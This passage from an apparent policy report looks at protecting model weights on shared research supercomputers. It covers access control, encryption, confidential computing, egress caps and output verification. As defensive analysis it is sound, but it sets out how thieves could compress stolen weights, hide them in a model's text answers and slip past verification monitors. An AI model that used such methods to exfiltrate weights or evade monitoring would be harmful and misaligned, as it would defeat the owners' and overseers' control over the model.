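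*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that leading companies hide or summarise a model's written reasoning because it is more useful to an imitator than the final answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning instead. The changes should lower an imitator's accuracy by more than a chosen margin and the original model's by no more than a much smaller margin.

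Such defences are likely to work less well in use than in tests. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test the imitation immediately after distillation. A real imitator would keep training it. After further reinforcement learning, simple attacks on current services improved the imitation's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaves enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. Hiding the reasoning more thoroughly would also keep it from scientists who study how models reach their answers.

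The three US agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. They say providers should inform legitimate researchers of such changes, but providers first have to identify them. On a research system, misidentifying a legitimate researcher could put false results into a published paper. It would be better to suspend a suspicious account openly and ask the project's members what they are doing.

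**Limiting queries.** Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, sending that many would take more than five years from one account, but only 20 days from 100 accounts. The same limit would not protect the hospital's calculator, which can be copied with three queries, and collecting the 5,000 answers from o1 would use no more than half of one account's daily limit.

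Honest researchers often need far more queries. Someone who runs a 10,000-question test ten times, to see how much the answers vary, needs 100,000. A research system could set limits for each project instead of each account, so that adding accounts to a project doesn't allow more queries. It could then raise a project's limit when its researchers explain why they need more.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the number of queries an imitator can send from the number of different prompts he has. A query limit restricts only the number of queries, so an imitator who chooses his prompts carefully may still learn a good deal.

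**Looking for coordinated use.** Anthropic's figures imply about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detecting extraction as traffic monitoring, because queries that look plausible individually can form a suspicious pattern together. CNAS suggests comparing accounts by what they ask, who owns them, where they connect from and how they behave over time.

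A class of 30 students working on the same exercise would also look coordinated. Suppose a system has 2,000 honest accounts and five that belong to an imitator, and its detector catches 90% of the imitator's accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The detector would flag about 20 honest accounts and four or five of the imitator's, and someone would have to investigate them all.

Monitoring also means storing what researchers ask, which may include unpublished ideas or patients' details. An imitator can also spread queries over several providers so that none sees the full pattern. CNAS recommends that companies share coded versions of suspicious prompts and other signals, but says uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows this. NAIRR's operations centre could coordinate similar sharing among resource providers if its security requirements gave it the authority.

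**Setting terms of use.** Terms of use can't prevent imitation, and they have little force against a company abroad using false names. They should work better on a research system, where a named user could lose their allocation of computing time and have to answer to a university. They also give the owner a clearer case if marks hidden in the answers later turn up in someone else's model.

A blanket ban on training with a model's answers would obstruct ordinary research. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used this kind of training, called distillation, in developing its open model Olmo 3. The terms of use should specify which models a project may train, whether it may release them and whom to ask for permission.

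The graduate student's language model needs none of these defences, because anyone will soon be able to download it. For the company's unreleased model, the laboratory should give access only to named staff, return text without probabilities and limit each project's use. When the company starts selling access in six months, imitators will be able to query the model through its public service, so strict limits at the laboratory will do much less to prevent distillation. The weights will still need the same protection.

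## Controlling who gets in and keeping projects apart

If the laboratory accepts the company's weights, it has to decide before the files arrive who may access them. Operators of any shared research system face the same decisions, in roughly the same order. They approve a project, check and train the people on it, give them a strong login and the least access their work needs, and place the work in the open zone or a secure enclave. They then separate the project from others on the system, clear each node between jobs, and remove everyone's access when the project ends.

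### Approving a project and training its users

The NAIRR Task Force planned to review projects more closely if they asked for more computing. A request worth about $1,000 would need only a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. Larger requests would need a full proposal, which expert panels would review at quarterly meetings.

This is a sensible way to share out scarce processors but a poor security check. The student's $14,000 run would go to a panel, while the hospital group's $340 model would need only the form, although its theft would do far more harm. The Task Force wanted requests for government-controlled data to go through the owners' existing approval processes, but a hospital's own notes aren't government data. A provider could fill this gap by adding a few questions to the form about whether the training data is restricted, who owns the weights, and when they will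 be public.

The provider depends on honest and informed answers. The policy guides of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, make whoever creates or owns information responsible for classifying it as sensitive or not. This works for patient records, which the law already covers. But no such law guides the leader of a project with a valuable model trained on public text, so the form needs to ask about the model as well as the data.

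In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) recommended hands-on security training for all users, with step-by-step instructions for anything they have to do themselves, such as sharing data and deciding who gets access and how much. In the hypothetical theft of the 70-billion-parameter model, the owners had left a folder open to everyone, so ten minutes of training on file permissions might have prevented it. The Task Force suggested that very simple classroom uses might be exempted from the training.

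### Screening by affiliation or nationality

Under the Task Force's plan, NAIRR's main users would be based in the United States and belong to an American university, non-profit, government body or federally funded small business. Eligibility would depend on where people work, so a foreign student at an American university would qualify.

Current research-security rules for NSF funding also mostly cover conduct and money. In July 2025, NSF updated its policies to include research-security training, a yearly certification about malign foreign talent recruitment programmes, a ban on Confucius Institutes and new deadlines for reporting foreign funding. In these recruitment programmes, a foreign government pays researchers in return for improper obligations, such as passing on unpublished work. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-funded language and culture centres. Someone who uses NAIRR without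 an NSF grant may fall outside these rules.

Nationality matters more at the national laboratories. Under American export-control law, showing certain technical data to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even inside the United States. Jeremy Ison told Congress that the three nuclear weapons laboratories have gone further and withdrawn access from nearly all citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

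Supporters of such bans argue that a government can pressure its citizens abroad, often through relatives at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. A background check may not reveal this risk, because a person may have done nothing wrong before coming under pressure.

Critics reply that nationality is a very weak clue to what an individual will do, and that a foreign state can also pay an American to work for it. Bans deprive research groups of good students and make honest colleagues feel like suspects. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage, after accepting that the programme had contributed to a perception of bias.

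A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the model. Suppose that one in 1,000 users from a listed country works for its intelligence service (an invented figure, since nobody knows the true one). A system that excluded 300 such users would have about a 26% chance of removing at least one agent, and it would turn away about 300 honest researchers. If training cost is a rough measure of what a thief gains, admitting one of those users would put an expected $14 at risk for the student's project and $500,000 for the company's $500 million model.

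A nationality ban across a whole research system is therefore much harder to justify than close checks on the few people who can access the company's weights, whatever their citizenship. Those checks should cover outside jobs and undisclosed affiliations. Linwei Ding was negotiating with a start-up while he copied Google's files, so such checks had a better chance of catching him than a nationality check.

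### The Five Safes in one medical project

The Task Force based many of its safeguards on the Five Safes, a British framework that divides protection into projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Here is how it applies to the hospital group that wants to train a model on doctors' notes.

| Part | What the Task Force asked for | What the hospital group and its provider do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Someone reviews and approves the research | The hospital and the provider approve one stated purpose, such as predicting readmissions |
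| Safe people | Users sign agreements and complete training, and the system monitors their access | Only named researchers can open the notes, and each signs for himself |
| Safe settings | A central platform puts the security rules into practice | The notes stay in a secure enclave with its own storage |
| Safe data | Safeguards reduce the risk of identifying people | The group removes names but still treats the notes as identifiable |
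| Safe outputs | Someone evaluates what leaves, under technical and contractual controls | Summary results can leave after a check; checkpoints can't |

Because the parts support each other, the group could relax the rules on people and settings if it could make the notes truly anonymous. But doctors write these notes as free text, and Jeremy Cohen, who managed health-data programmes at Oak Ridge, said in OLCF's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) that no tool could reliably strip identifying details from such notes. Tools may have improved since then, but a hospital would need good evidence before relying on one.

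Statisticians developed the framework for researchers who study confidential records and take away tables of results. A trained model fits it badly because it is both an output and a partial copy of the data. A reviewer can read a table of readmission rates and see that it names nobody, but can't check a model's 9 billion numbers that way, which is another reason to keep every checkpoint in the enclave with the notes.

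### Strong login and zero trust

A zero-trust system treats every request as potentially hostile, even one from inside the network, whereas a traditional system checks people at the edge of the network and largely trusts them afterwards. For each request, the zero-trust system checks who is asking, from what device and for which resource. It grants access for one session at a time and only to what the user needs.

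*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes how Alam, Woods and colleagues built this into Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer designed for 5,448 graphics processors. It serves universities and the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), so it has to be both easy to access and well protected.

To use Isambard, a researcher first proves her identity through her own university, using more than one factor. Isambard's access service then issues a signed certificate that lets her log in for a limited time. She connects through a bastion, a locked-down machine that only relays connections to the login nodes. Each service has its own permissions, and her role as a researcher or project leader applies only where someone has granted it.

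Administrators use separate accounts, a separate network and roles that expire. No administrator has root access to every service. The bastions also have a kill switch that lets staff outside the Isambard team disconnect one user or everybody.

In the hypothetical theft described earlier, the intruder used an SSH key that a malicious package had copied from the student's laptop. An ordinary key may work for years, and a thief can sell it. On Isambard, the intruder would need a current certificate, so an old copy would be useless. But even a one-hour certificate would leave enough time to download 140 GB, which takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The package could also steal the next certificate when the student logs in. Short-lived logins therefore work best against stolen credentials that thieves collect in bulk and use later.

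Isambard also depends on how carefully each university checks the identities of its own people. The international service that links university logins covers more than 8,000 login and service providers, and Alam and colleagues consider its lack of controls over the quality of identity checks a major challenge. Their paper describes a working design that they built themselves, and it doesn't report any test of how well the design resists an attacker.

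### The open zone and the secure enclave

The NAIRR Task Force's interim report explicitly recommended zero trust for the whole of NAIRR. Its final report instead recommended the NIST guidelines that apply to government, alongside the Five Safes. The open zone would follow open-science practice, while every enclave in the secure zone would meet the same controls. If an owner of restricted data requires a system to be formally authorised before handling the data, the secure zone's provider would have to obtain that authorisation.

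More important for model theft, the final report discusses the secure zone only in terms of data, whereas the interim report offered secure enclaves to people working with sensitive data "or algorithms". The final wording leaves out valuable models trained on public text. NAIRR's operations centre could restore the interim wording without building anything new.

The NAIRR pilot already has secure resources. *One Year In*, by the non-profit partner OpenMined, mentions an Oak Ridge project that used them to develop models for generating cancer reports under health-privacy law.

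Oak Ridge also shows how an enclave can share a supercomputer with open science. Its computing facility has three levels, according to an undated presentation by Fuson.

| Level | Login | Storage and sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Password | Separate file systems; used for training new users |
| Moderate | Two factors | Depends on an export-control review; the more restricted projects can't share files with others |
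| Enhanced | Two factors, from approved network addresses only | Separate file systems, login nodes and data transfer nodes; no long-term storage |

The moderate level's ban on sharing would have prevented the open folder in the hypothetical theft. But the ban results from an export-control review, so whether it applies to a project depends on the law covering its data, not the value of its model.

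The enhanced level uses a framework called CITADEL. Oak Ridge developed it from a prototype for analysing records from the Million Veteran Program, a health study by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Lab and Veterans Affairs Use Summit Supercomputer Security Framework* (2022) describes how researchers worked in a protected data system and opened a secure tunnel to Summit, then Oak Ridge's main supercomputer, for the heavy calculations. OLCF promised to keep the veterans' data completely separate from other sponsors' health data. A team of professional attackers tested the system before the laboratory approved it, and an outside body accredited it.

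The enclave has its own entrances and storage but shares processors with the main machine, which saves money. At $3 per processor-hour, reserving a node with eight graphics processors for a year would use about $210,000 of computing time, though the hospital group could finish its training on that node in 14 hours. But an ordinary project may use the same node the next day, so the enclave's protection depends on what happens to the node between the two jobs.

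### Separating projects and clearing nodes

The provider can give each job whole nodes, so that two projects never run on the same node at the same time. This removes many of the ways for one project's users to spy on another project. However, a job that needs only one graphics processor on a node with four leaves the other three idle, so a centre might apply this rule only to sensitive projects.

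On the shared file system, the provider can stop users from opening a folder to everybody and offer shared groups for people who need to work together. On the login nodes, it can hide each user's running programs from other users and block connections to a notebook from anyone except the person who started it.

When a job ends, the scheduler can run a cleaning script before it gives the node to anyone else. The script stops leftover programs, deletes temporary files and overwrites the graphics processors' memory. Overwriting a processor's 80 GB of memory takes 0.04 seconds at 2 terabytes per second, a typical speed for this kind of memory.

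Restarting the node from a clean copy of its software is more thorough, since it also removes many malicious programs. If a restart takes ten minutes, it adds about 0.2% to the student's three-day job, but after a five-minute class exercise it would keep the node out of use for twice as long as the exercise itself. A centre could therefore restart nodes whenever they move between the enclave and ordinary work, and rely on the cleaning script otherwise.

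### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls and three baselines, which are standard selections from it for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. In May 2026 it issued *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) for supercomputers. An overlay is a set of changes to a baseline for one kind of system. This one starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls to systems that have to stay fast. The 2025 draft had 288 controls in all, so most needed no change.

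Five of the adapted controls are directly relevant to model theft. The table's wording follows the draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), and the final version may differ in detail.

| Control | What it asks for | Adjustment for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Users reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them and can't log in to storage servers | They still read and write files through the file system |
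| Identification (IA-2) | Multifactor login on entry, and again when someone changes identity | No second check when moving between nodes under the same identity |
| Least functionality (CM-7) | The centre limits what software can do | Users may run their own programs, so the centre isolates them instead of approving each one |
| Shared resources (SC-4) | The centre prevents information from passing between users through shared hardware | The centre clears each user's data from graphics processors before the next user gets them |
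| Data in transit (SC-8) | The centre protects data moving over networks | A private network can replace encryption inside the machine |

The control on shared resources should be easy to meet because a processor can overwrite its memory quickly. But CSF Tools' *SC-4*, a page that reproduces NIST's catalogue, lists the control only in the moderate and high baselines. A centre that follows the low baseline could therefore leave one project's weights in memory for the next project.

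Some of the other adjustments conflict with zero trust. Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer operators often don't ask users to prove their identity again during a session, because an interruption could break a long transfer or an interactive job. Isambard's time-limited certificates show that a centre can be stricter at login. After login, keeping users apart still depends heavily on the operating system, so a kernel flaw such as Bad Epoll remains dangerous even if every user logged in correctly.

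According to the draft overlay, a system serving separate tenants may need its own overlay, and a shared research system comes close to that description. NIST's guidance is also voluntary outside the federal government, so a university centre in NAIRR would have to follow it only if a contract or the operations centre required it. The operations centre could quickly meet its duty to set security requirements by adopting the overlay as a minimum, and it could add rules on separating projects.

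### Who holds the encryption key

Encryption at rest means storing files in scrambled form. On most large systems, the storage servers hold the key and unscramble a file whenever an authorised user opens it. This protects the data if someone steals a disk or the centre throws one away. It doesn't keep users out of each other's files, because the server will also unscramble a file for another user if the folder's permissions are too loose, or for an intruder with root access.

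CITADEL uses an encrypted file system, but OLCF didn't say in its announcement who holds the keys. Under the draft overlay, each centre chooses how to protect stored data and may use different methods for different storage systems.

A project is much better protected if it encrypts its checkpoints itself and keeps the key elsewhere, perhaps on a server at its university. An open folder, a forgotten archive copy or a curious storage administrator then no longer exposes the model.

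Encrypting checkpoints adds little work. If one processor core can encrypt 2 GB per second, it takes 49 seconds to encrypt a full 98 GB checkpoint of the student's model. Spreading the work over 16 nodes cuts this to about three seconds every few hours.

Managing the key is harder, because a job may start when nobody is available to type a password. If the researcher puts the key in the job script, anyone who can read the script can read the model, so the project needs a key server that gives the key only to the project's own jobs. Losing the key also means losing the model. A small group may reasonably decide that this is a bigger risk than theft, especially if it plans to publish soon.

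Even with good key management, the weights have to be readable while the job uses them, so someone with root access to the compute node can take the key or the weights from its memory.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that protects a running job from the people who operate the machine. The main processor encrypts the job's memory with a key that even the root user can't read. The graphics processor blocks outside access to its memory, and the two processors encrypt the data they exchange.

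The project also needs proof that the protection is on before it releases any secrets. The chips produce a signed report on themselves and the software they have loaded, a step called attestation. The project's key server checks the report and sends the key only if everything matches. An administrator can still stop the job or see how long it ran, but can't read the weights.

In a 2024 benchmark study of language models on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models with long inputs. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor. The tests used finished models, whereas training across many nodes also sends large amounts of data over the fast internal network, so the hospital group shouldn't assume that its slowdown would be as small.

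Someone who can open the server can also attack its hardware. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory, and used the encrypted traffic to work out secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With these keys, they could make an unprotected job appear to be running under Nvidia's protection. A project that relied on the false report would have sent its own key to the attacker. Battering RAM, another attack from the same autumn, needed only a $50 device but worked on an older type of memory.

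Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. Confidential computing is a strong barrier to a remote intruder with root access, but a much weaker one to a technician with time alone in the machine room. It helps against the traffic-recording attack that Jain and colleagues described in 2026, since the recording would contain only encrypted data. The laboratory would still need locks, cameras and a rule that two people open a server together.

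The feature may also be hard to use on a large supercomputer, because it usually runs each job inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. Alam and colleagues concluded that they couldn't readily use virtual machines to separate users on Isambard, because its users need the full speed of the hardware. A small enclave is a more realistic place to start using it.

### Removing access when the project ends

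Under the Task Force's plan, a small allocation would typically expire after a year. Expiry alone may stop new jobs but leave the project's files and logins in place, so the provider also needs to cancel queued jobs, close the project's group, revoke any access tokens, and delete the files or return them to their owner.

People often leave a project before it ends. On a system like Isambard, which uses federated login, a student can no longer get a certificate once she graduates and her university closes her account. An SSH key stored on an ordinary login node might still work. Federated login therefore helps even when nobody tells the provider that a student is leaving. It won't help if her university lets graduates keep their accounts, so project leaders should confirm their list of members every few months.

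Project-held keys make the final deletion easier. The hospital group has decided to delete every checkpoint, but copies may exist in five or six places, including some that nobody remembers. If the group encrypted them all, it can make every copy unreadable at once by destroying the key. Any copy saved unencrypted would still be readable, which is a good reason to forbid such copies from the beginning.

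### What a university centre can realistically achieve

RAND's 2024 study of model weights sets a demanding standard for these controls. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, an owner has to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people who can reach them and run a programme to detect dishonest staff. SL5 requires much more, including completely isolated networks. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the evidence in this section.

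| Requirement | Level | Can a university centre meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | SL1 and above | Yes, for every user |
| Weights on a few systems, with few people able to reach them | SL3 | Yes in a small enclave, but not on the general file system |
| A programme against insiders | SL3 | For its own administrators; only partly for users who work elsewhere |
| Two independent layers of protection | SL3 | Partly, if the project holds its own key |
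| Completely isolated networks and eight independent layers | SL5 | No |

The fourth row is only partial because the two layers can fail together. Suppose the layers are file permissions and the project's encryption. A thief who gets root access to a storage server can bypass the permissions but still needs the key. If he gets root access to the compute node while the job is running, he can bypass both. Confidential computing would make the layers more independent.

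Unclear responsibility for security is an obstacle, as well as money. Internet2, a consortium that runs a network for American universities, describes a workshop series on protected research systems in *Secure Research Environments Phase 1*. The first part raised "hard questions about who owns research security", and the next workshop was meant to begin answering them. A centre can buy encrypted storage in a few months, but it can't run an insider-threat programme until the university decides who may investigate a professor's student.

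A university centre can therefore aim for SL2 across its open system, with some SL3 measures against dishonest users, and aim for most of SL3 in a small enclave. These levels are enough for the student's model and close to what the hospital group needs. The centre should turn down the company's unreleased weights, which call for SL4. A national laboratory with its own guards, cleared staff and dedicated nodes has a better chance of reaching SL4, but strong logins and a CITADEL-style enclave on borrowed processors wouldn't be enough.

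## Limiting what can leave the system

Even in a well-run enclave, a project has to trust the kernel, the administrators and everyone with a valid login. If one of them fails, a thief may be able to read the weights. A limit on outbound data can still slow the theft, because the thief has to copy the files out of the system. This holds whether the thief used a stolen key, a kernel flaw or their own account.

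### How a cap buys time

Model weights suit this defence because they are large and a thief needs nearly all of them. Someone who copies 1% of a hospital's records has some patients' records, but 1% of a model's weights won't run. And however skilled the thief is, he can't take out more information than the cap allows:

time = size / rate

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief can transfer the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint in about two minutes. Under a cap of 20 GB a day, the transfer takes seven days. If the thief can first compress the weights sixteenfold, to 8.75 GB, it takes about ten and a half hours under the same cap.

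A defender can also use the formula to choose a cap. If a centre might need three days to notice and stop a theft that begins on a holiday weekend, the cap has to be below 2.9 GB a day to keep part of that 8.75 GB inside until then.

A cap's period matters as much as its amount. Caps of 20 GB a day and 600 GB a month allow the same total, but under the monthly cap all 140 GB can leave in the first two minutes. The cap also has to cover every network route out of the system, including internet relays and storage shared over the campus network, but it cannot stop someone from carrying out a disk.

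A patient thief can wait out a daily transfer limit. The group that broke into the REDCap server stayed for about 26 months, long enough to move 140 GB more than 100 times at 20 GB a day. The delay a limit creates helps only if the centre also has alarms for unusual transfers and someone to respond to them.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits for AI companies in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He estimated about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing a model's answers would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

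Anthropic adopted the idea the following year. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. The controls were among more than 100 new security measures, and the company considered them more experimental than the others it described. In May 2025 it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. The measures as a whole were meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

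Working out the limits had already made suspicious traffic easier for the company to detect, because its staff had to learn how data was leaving its systems. A research centre could get the same benefit by recording each project's outgoing traffic for a few months before capping it.

### How much a thief can compress the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues report sixteenfold compression in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in January 2026. They point out that the usual methods stop at about fourfold because the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief doesn't need speed. He can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by training it further on his own machines.

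Brown and colleagues compressed two open models, retrained them, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight (originally 16) | Compression | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
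| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper describes compression from 16 bits to 1.15 bits as sixteenfold, but the ratio is about 14. For the 140 GB checkpoint, this correction raises the transfer time from ten and a half hours to twelve.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, while the smaller one lost fewer than two at 1.15. But Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on only 50 million tokens and the smaller one on 1 billion, so the gap may come from the shorter retraining and not from the model's size.

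The paper's abstract also mentions compression of up to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for this is much weaker. When the researchers compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, the weights stayed close to the originals on average. However, they never ran the compressed model on a test, and small errors in the weights can add up to bad answers.

Repairing a copy would probably be cheap. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the medical model, retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens would take one processor about 292 hours and cost about $875. Nobody has shown that 1 billion tokens would be enough to repair a model of that size. But even 100 times as much retraining would cost about $87,500, which is small compared with the cost of a model that took millions of dollars to train.

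Fourfold compression is routine, so a defender should never plan for less. Sixteenfold is a sensible cautious figure for valuable models. With a cap of 20 GB a day, it gives these times:

| Model size | No cap, 10 gigabits per second | Cap, no compression | Cap, 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 11 seconds | 17 hours | 1 hour |
| 70 billion parameters | 2 minutes | 7 days | 10.5 hours |
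| 1 trillion parameters | 27 minutes | 100 days | 6 days |

Under the same cap, a centre has most of a week to stop the theft of the largest model but an hour to stop the theft of the graduate student's. Caps therefore protect the largest commercial models much better than typical academic ones.

Compressing the weights also gives the defender less time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by someone who hides the weights in the text answers it sends to users. Under their assumptions, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. The estimate leaves out the processing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which the defender might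 notice. It also assumes more compression than the tests achieved without seriously damaging the model.

They then compared three ways of protecting the weights themselves. One was to fine-tune a model to resist compression, but this made its weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. A thief could undo much of this rearrangement. Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer after a few dozen training steps, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

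They preferred the third method, a forensic watermark, in which the owner makes tiny changes to the weights that record where and when a copy was made. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still fully readable after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether someone could remove it deliberately. A watermark can help an owner prove a theft but doesn't slow it down, so a centre that wants more time still has to limit its traffic.

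### When a model's answers have to leave

A centre can forbid moving weights off its system, but if it lets outsiders query a model, it must still send out the answers. An intruder who controls the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The online discussion *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* calls answers the one channel that a company can't eliminate by capping outgoing data, because sending them is the purpose of the data centre.

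An early proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), suggested that a second language model could measure how predictable each answer is and flag anything that doesn't read like ordinary language. The filter wouldn't have to check everything, because even if 1 GB a day went out unchecked, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to send, or less with compression. But that limit would be far too high to protect the student's model, which could be sent out in 14 days, or in less than one day after sixteenfold compression.

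A skilled intruder could also hide data in text that reads naturally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a way to check whether the model would have produced each answer. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore make almost the same choices. Small rounding differences between processors left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

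Their system works like this:

1. The server that passes answers to users records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. It scores how likely each token was, given the seed, and flags tokens that rounding differences can't explain.
4. Security staff investigate when the flagged tokens form a pattern.

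The second server already has the complete answer, so it can check all the tokens at once, which takes much less computing than writing the answer did. It also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 answers at random gives a 99% chance of picking at least one that does.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. With the largest model, an intruder trying to avoid being flagged could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry data. The theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long, so one that would otherwise take a day would take more than six months.

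The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%. The main text gives 0.01% and the online discussion gives about the same, so 0.01% is probably right. If the rate applies to each token, 0.01% means about one false alarm in every 20 answers of 500 tokens, while 1% would mean about five in every answer.

These results hold only if the intruder can't control the checking server, alter the records, influence the seeds, or predict which answers the system will check, and has no other way to get data out, such as a timing channel. Rinberg and colleagues say that the system can't be the only defense, and it detects theft but doesn't prevent it. On a research system, it would suit a laboratory that runs one fixed model for its scientists, but it would be of little use to projects that change their models and code every day.

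*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) looks at ways to lower the cap. Text compresses much better than weights, so if a centre compresses the answers before they cross the capped connection and restores them on the other side, it can set a lower cap and still give honest users everything they asked for.

They tested three methods, which differ in how much of the original answer survives:

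| Method | Size after compression | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| A language model predicts the text, with small add-ons trained for each topic | 9% (18% without the add-ons) | The exact answer |
| The model first rewrites its answer briefly | 3.4% to 3.9% | A shorter answer |
| A weaker model outside asks ten yes-or-no questions | 0.06% to 0.4% | The weaker model's revised answer |

The exact method is the safest choice for science. Both sides of the connection need a copy of the same language model, and the copies must make identical predictions, so the rounding differences that complicate checking are a problem here too.

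In the question method, only ten bits leave the protected area, one for each answer. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and the stronger model had got right. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%. Much of that gain didn't come from the stronger model. On one set of school maths problems, the weaker model solved 19% of these problems by answering its own questions and 23% with the stronger model's answers. In the main tests, the stronger model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. The blog post *Text compression can help secure model weights*, by one of the researchers, says the method isn't ready for production.

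Compressing outgoing text lets a defender set a lower cap on outgoing data, but a thief can also compress the model's weights, so the two effects partly cancel out. Suppose a service sends out 20 GB of text a day, and lossless compression lets it lower its daily cap to 1.8 GB. If neither side compressed anything, a thief would need seven days to send out a 140 GB model. If he compressed the model to 8.75 GB, he would need ten and a half hours under a 20 GB cap, or about five days under the 1.8 GB cap.

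The blog post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. Without compression, a cap on outgoing data would therefore delay a theft by only a day. A national laboratory with a few hundred users sends out much less text, so it could set a far lower cap.

### Researchers take large files home

Limiting downloads from a research system is hard because users legitimately take home trained models, simulation results and datasets. These downloads can be much larger than the 140 GB a thief might take. At a limit of 20 GB a day, for example, a project would need 250 days to download 5 TB of climate data.

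Centres have also built their networks for fast transfers, which is why, as Guo and colleagues explain, many use a Science DMZ instead of an ordinary firewall. Firewalls slow transfers because of the way long-distance connections react to lost data. A firewall that examines traffic may drop a few packets when a burst arrives, and the sending computer takes each loss as a sign of congestion and slows down. For traditional internet connections, a standard approximation is:

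speed ≈ packet size / (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)

With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 50 milliseconds and one packet lost in 10,000, a single connection runs at about 23 megabits per second and would need more than 13 hours to move 140 GB. A 10-gigabit connection with no losses moves the same data in two minutes. Newer methods slow down less when packets are lost, and transfer programs open many connections at once, but researchers still lose a lot of time to a busy firewall.

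A Science DMZ puts the transfer nodes close to the outside connection, where the router uses simple rules to limit which machines may connect. The nodes run little besides transfer software. The centre gives up close inspection of the traffic in return for speed, but it loses little security because most transfers are encrypted and a firewall couldn't read them.

An egress limit fits this design well because it only requires counting bytes, which a router can do at full speed. But a router usually identifies traffic by network address, not by project, so the transfer software has to keep the count for each project. An intruder with root access to the transfer node could turn that count off. The router should therefore keep its own total for the node, and it should be controlled by different administrators from those who run the node.

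### Four ways to control large transfers

The centre could give every project the same cap on outgoing data, have someone approve large transfers, have people review the files, or keep weights inside an enclave permanently. The comparison below uses the arithmetic and the report's hypothetical cases because there is little public evidence about how these policies work at research centres.

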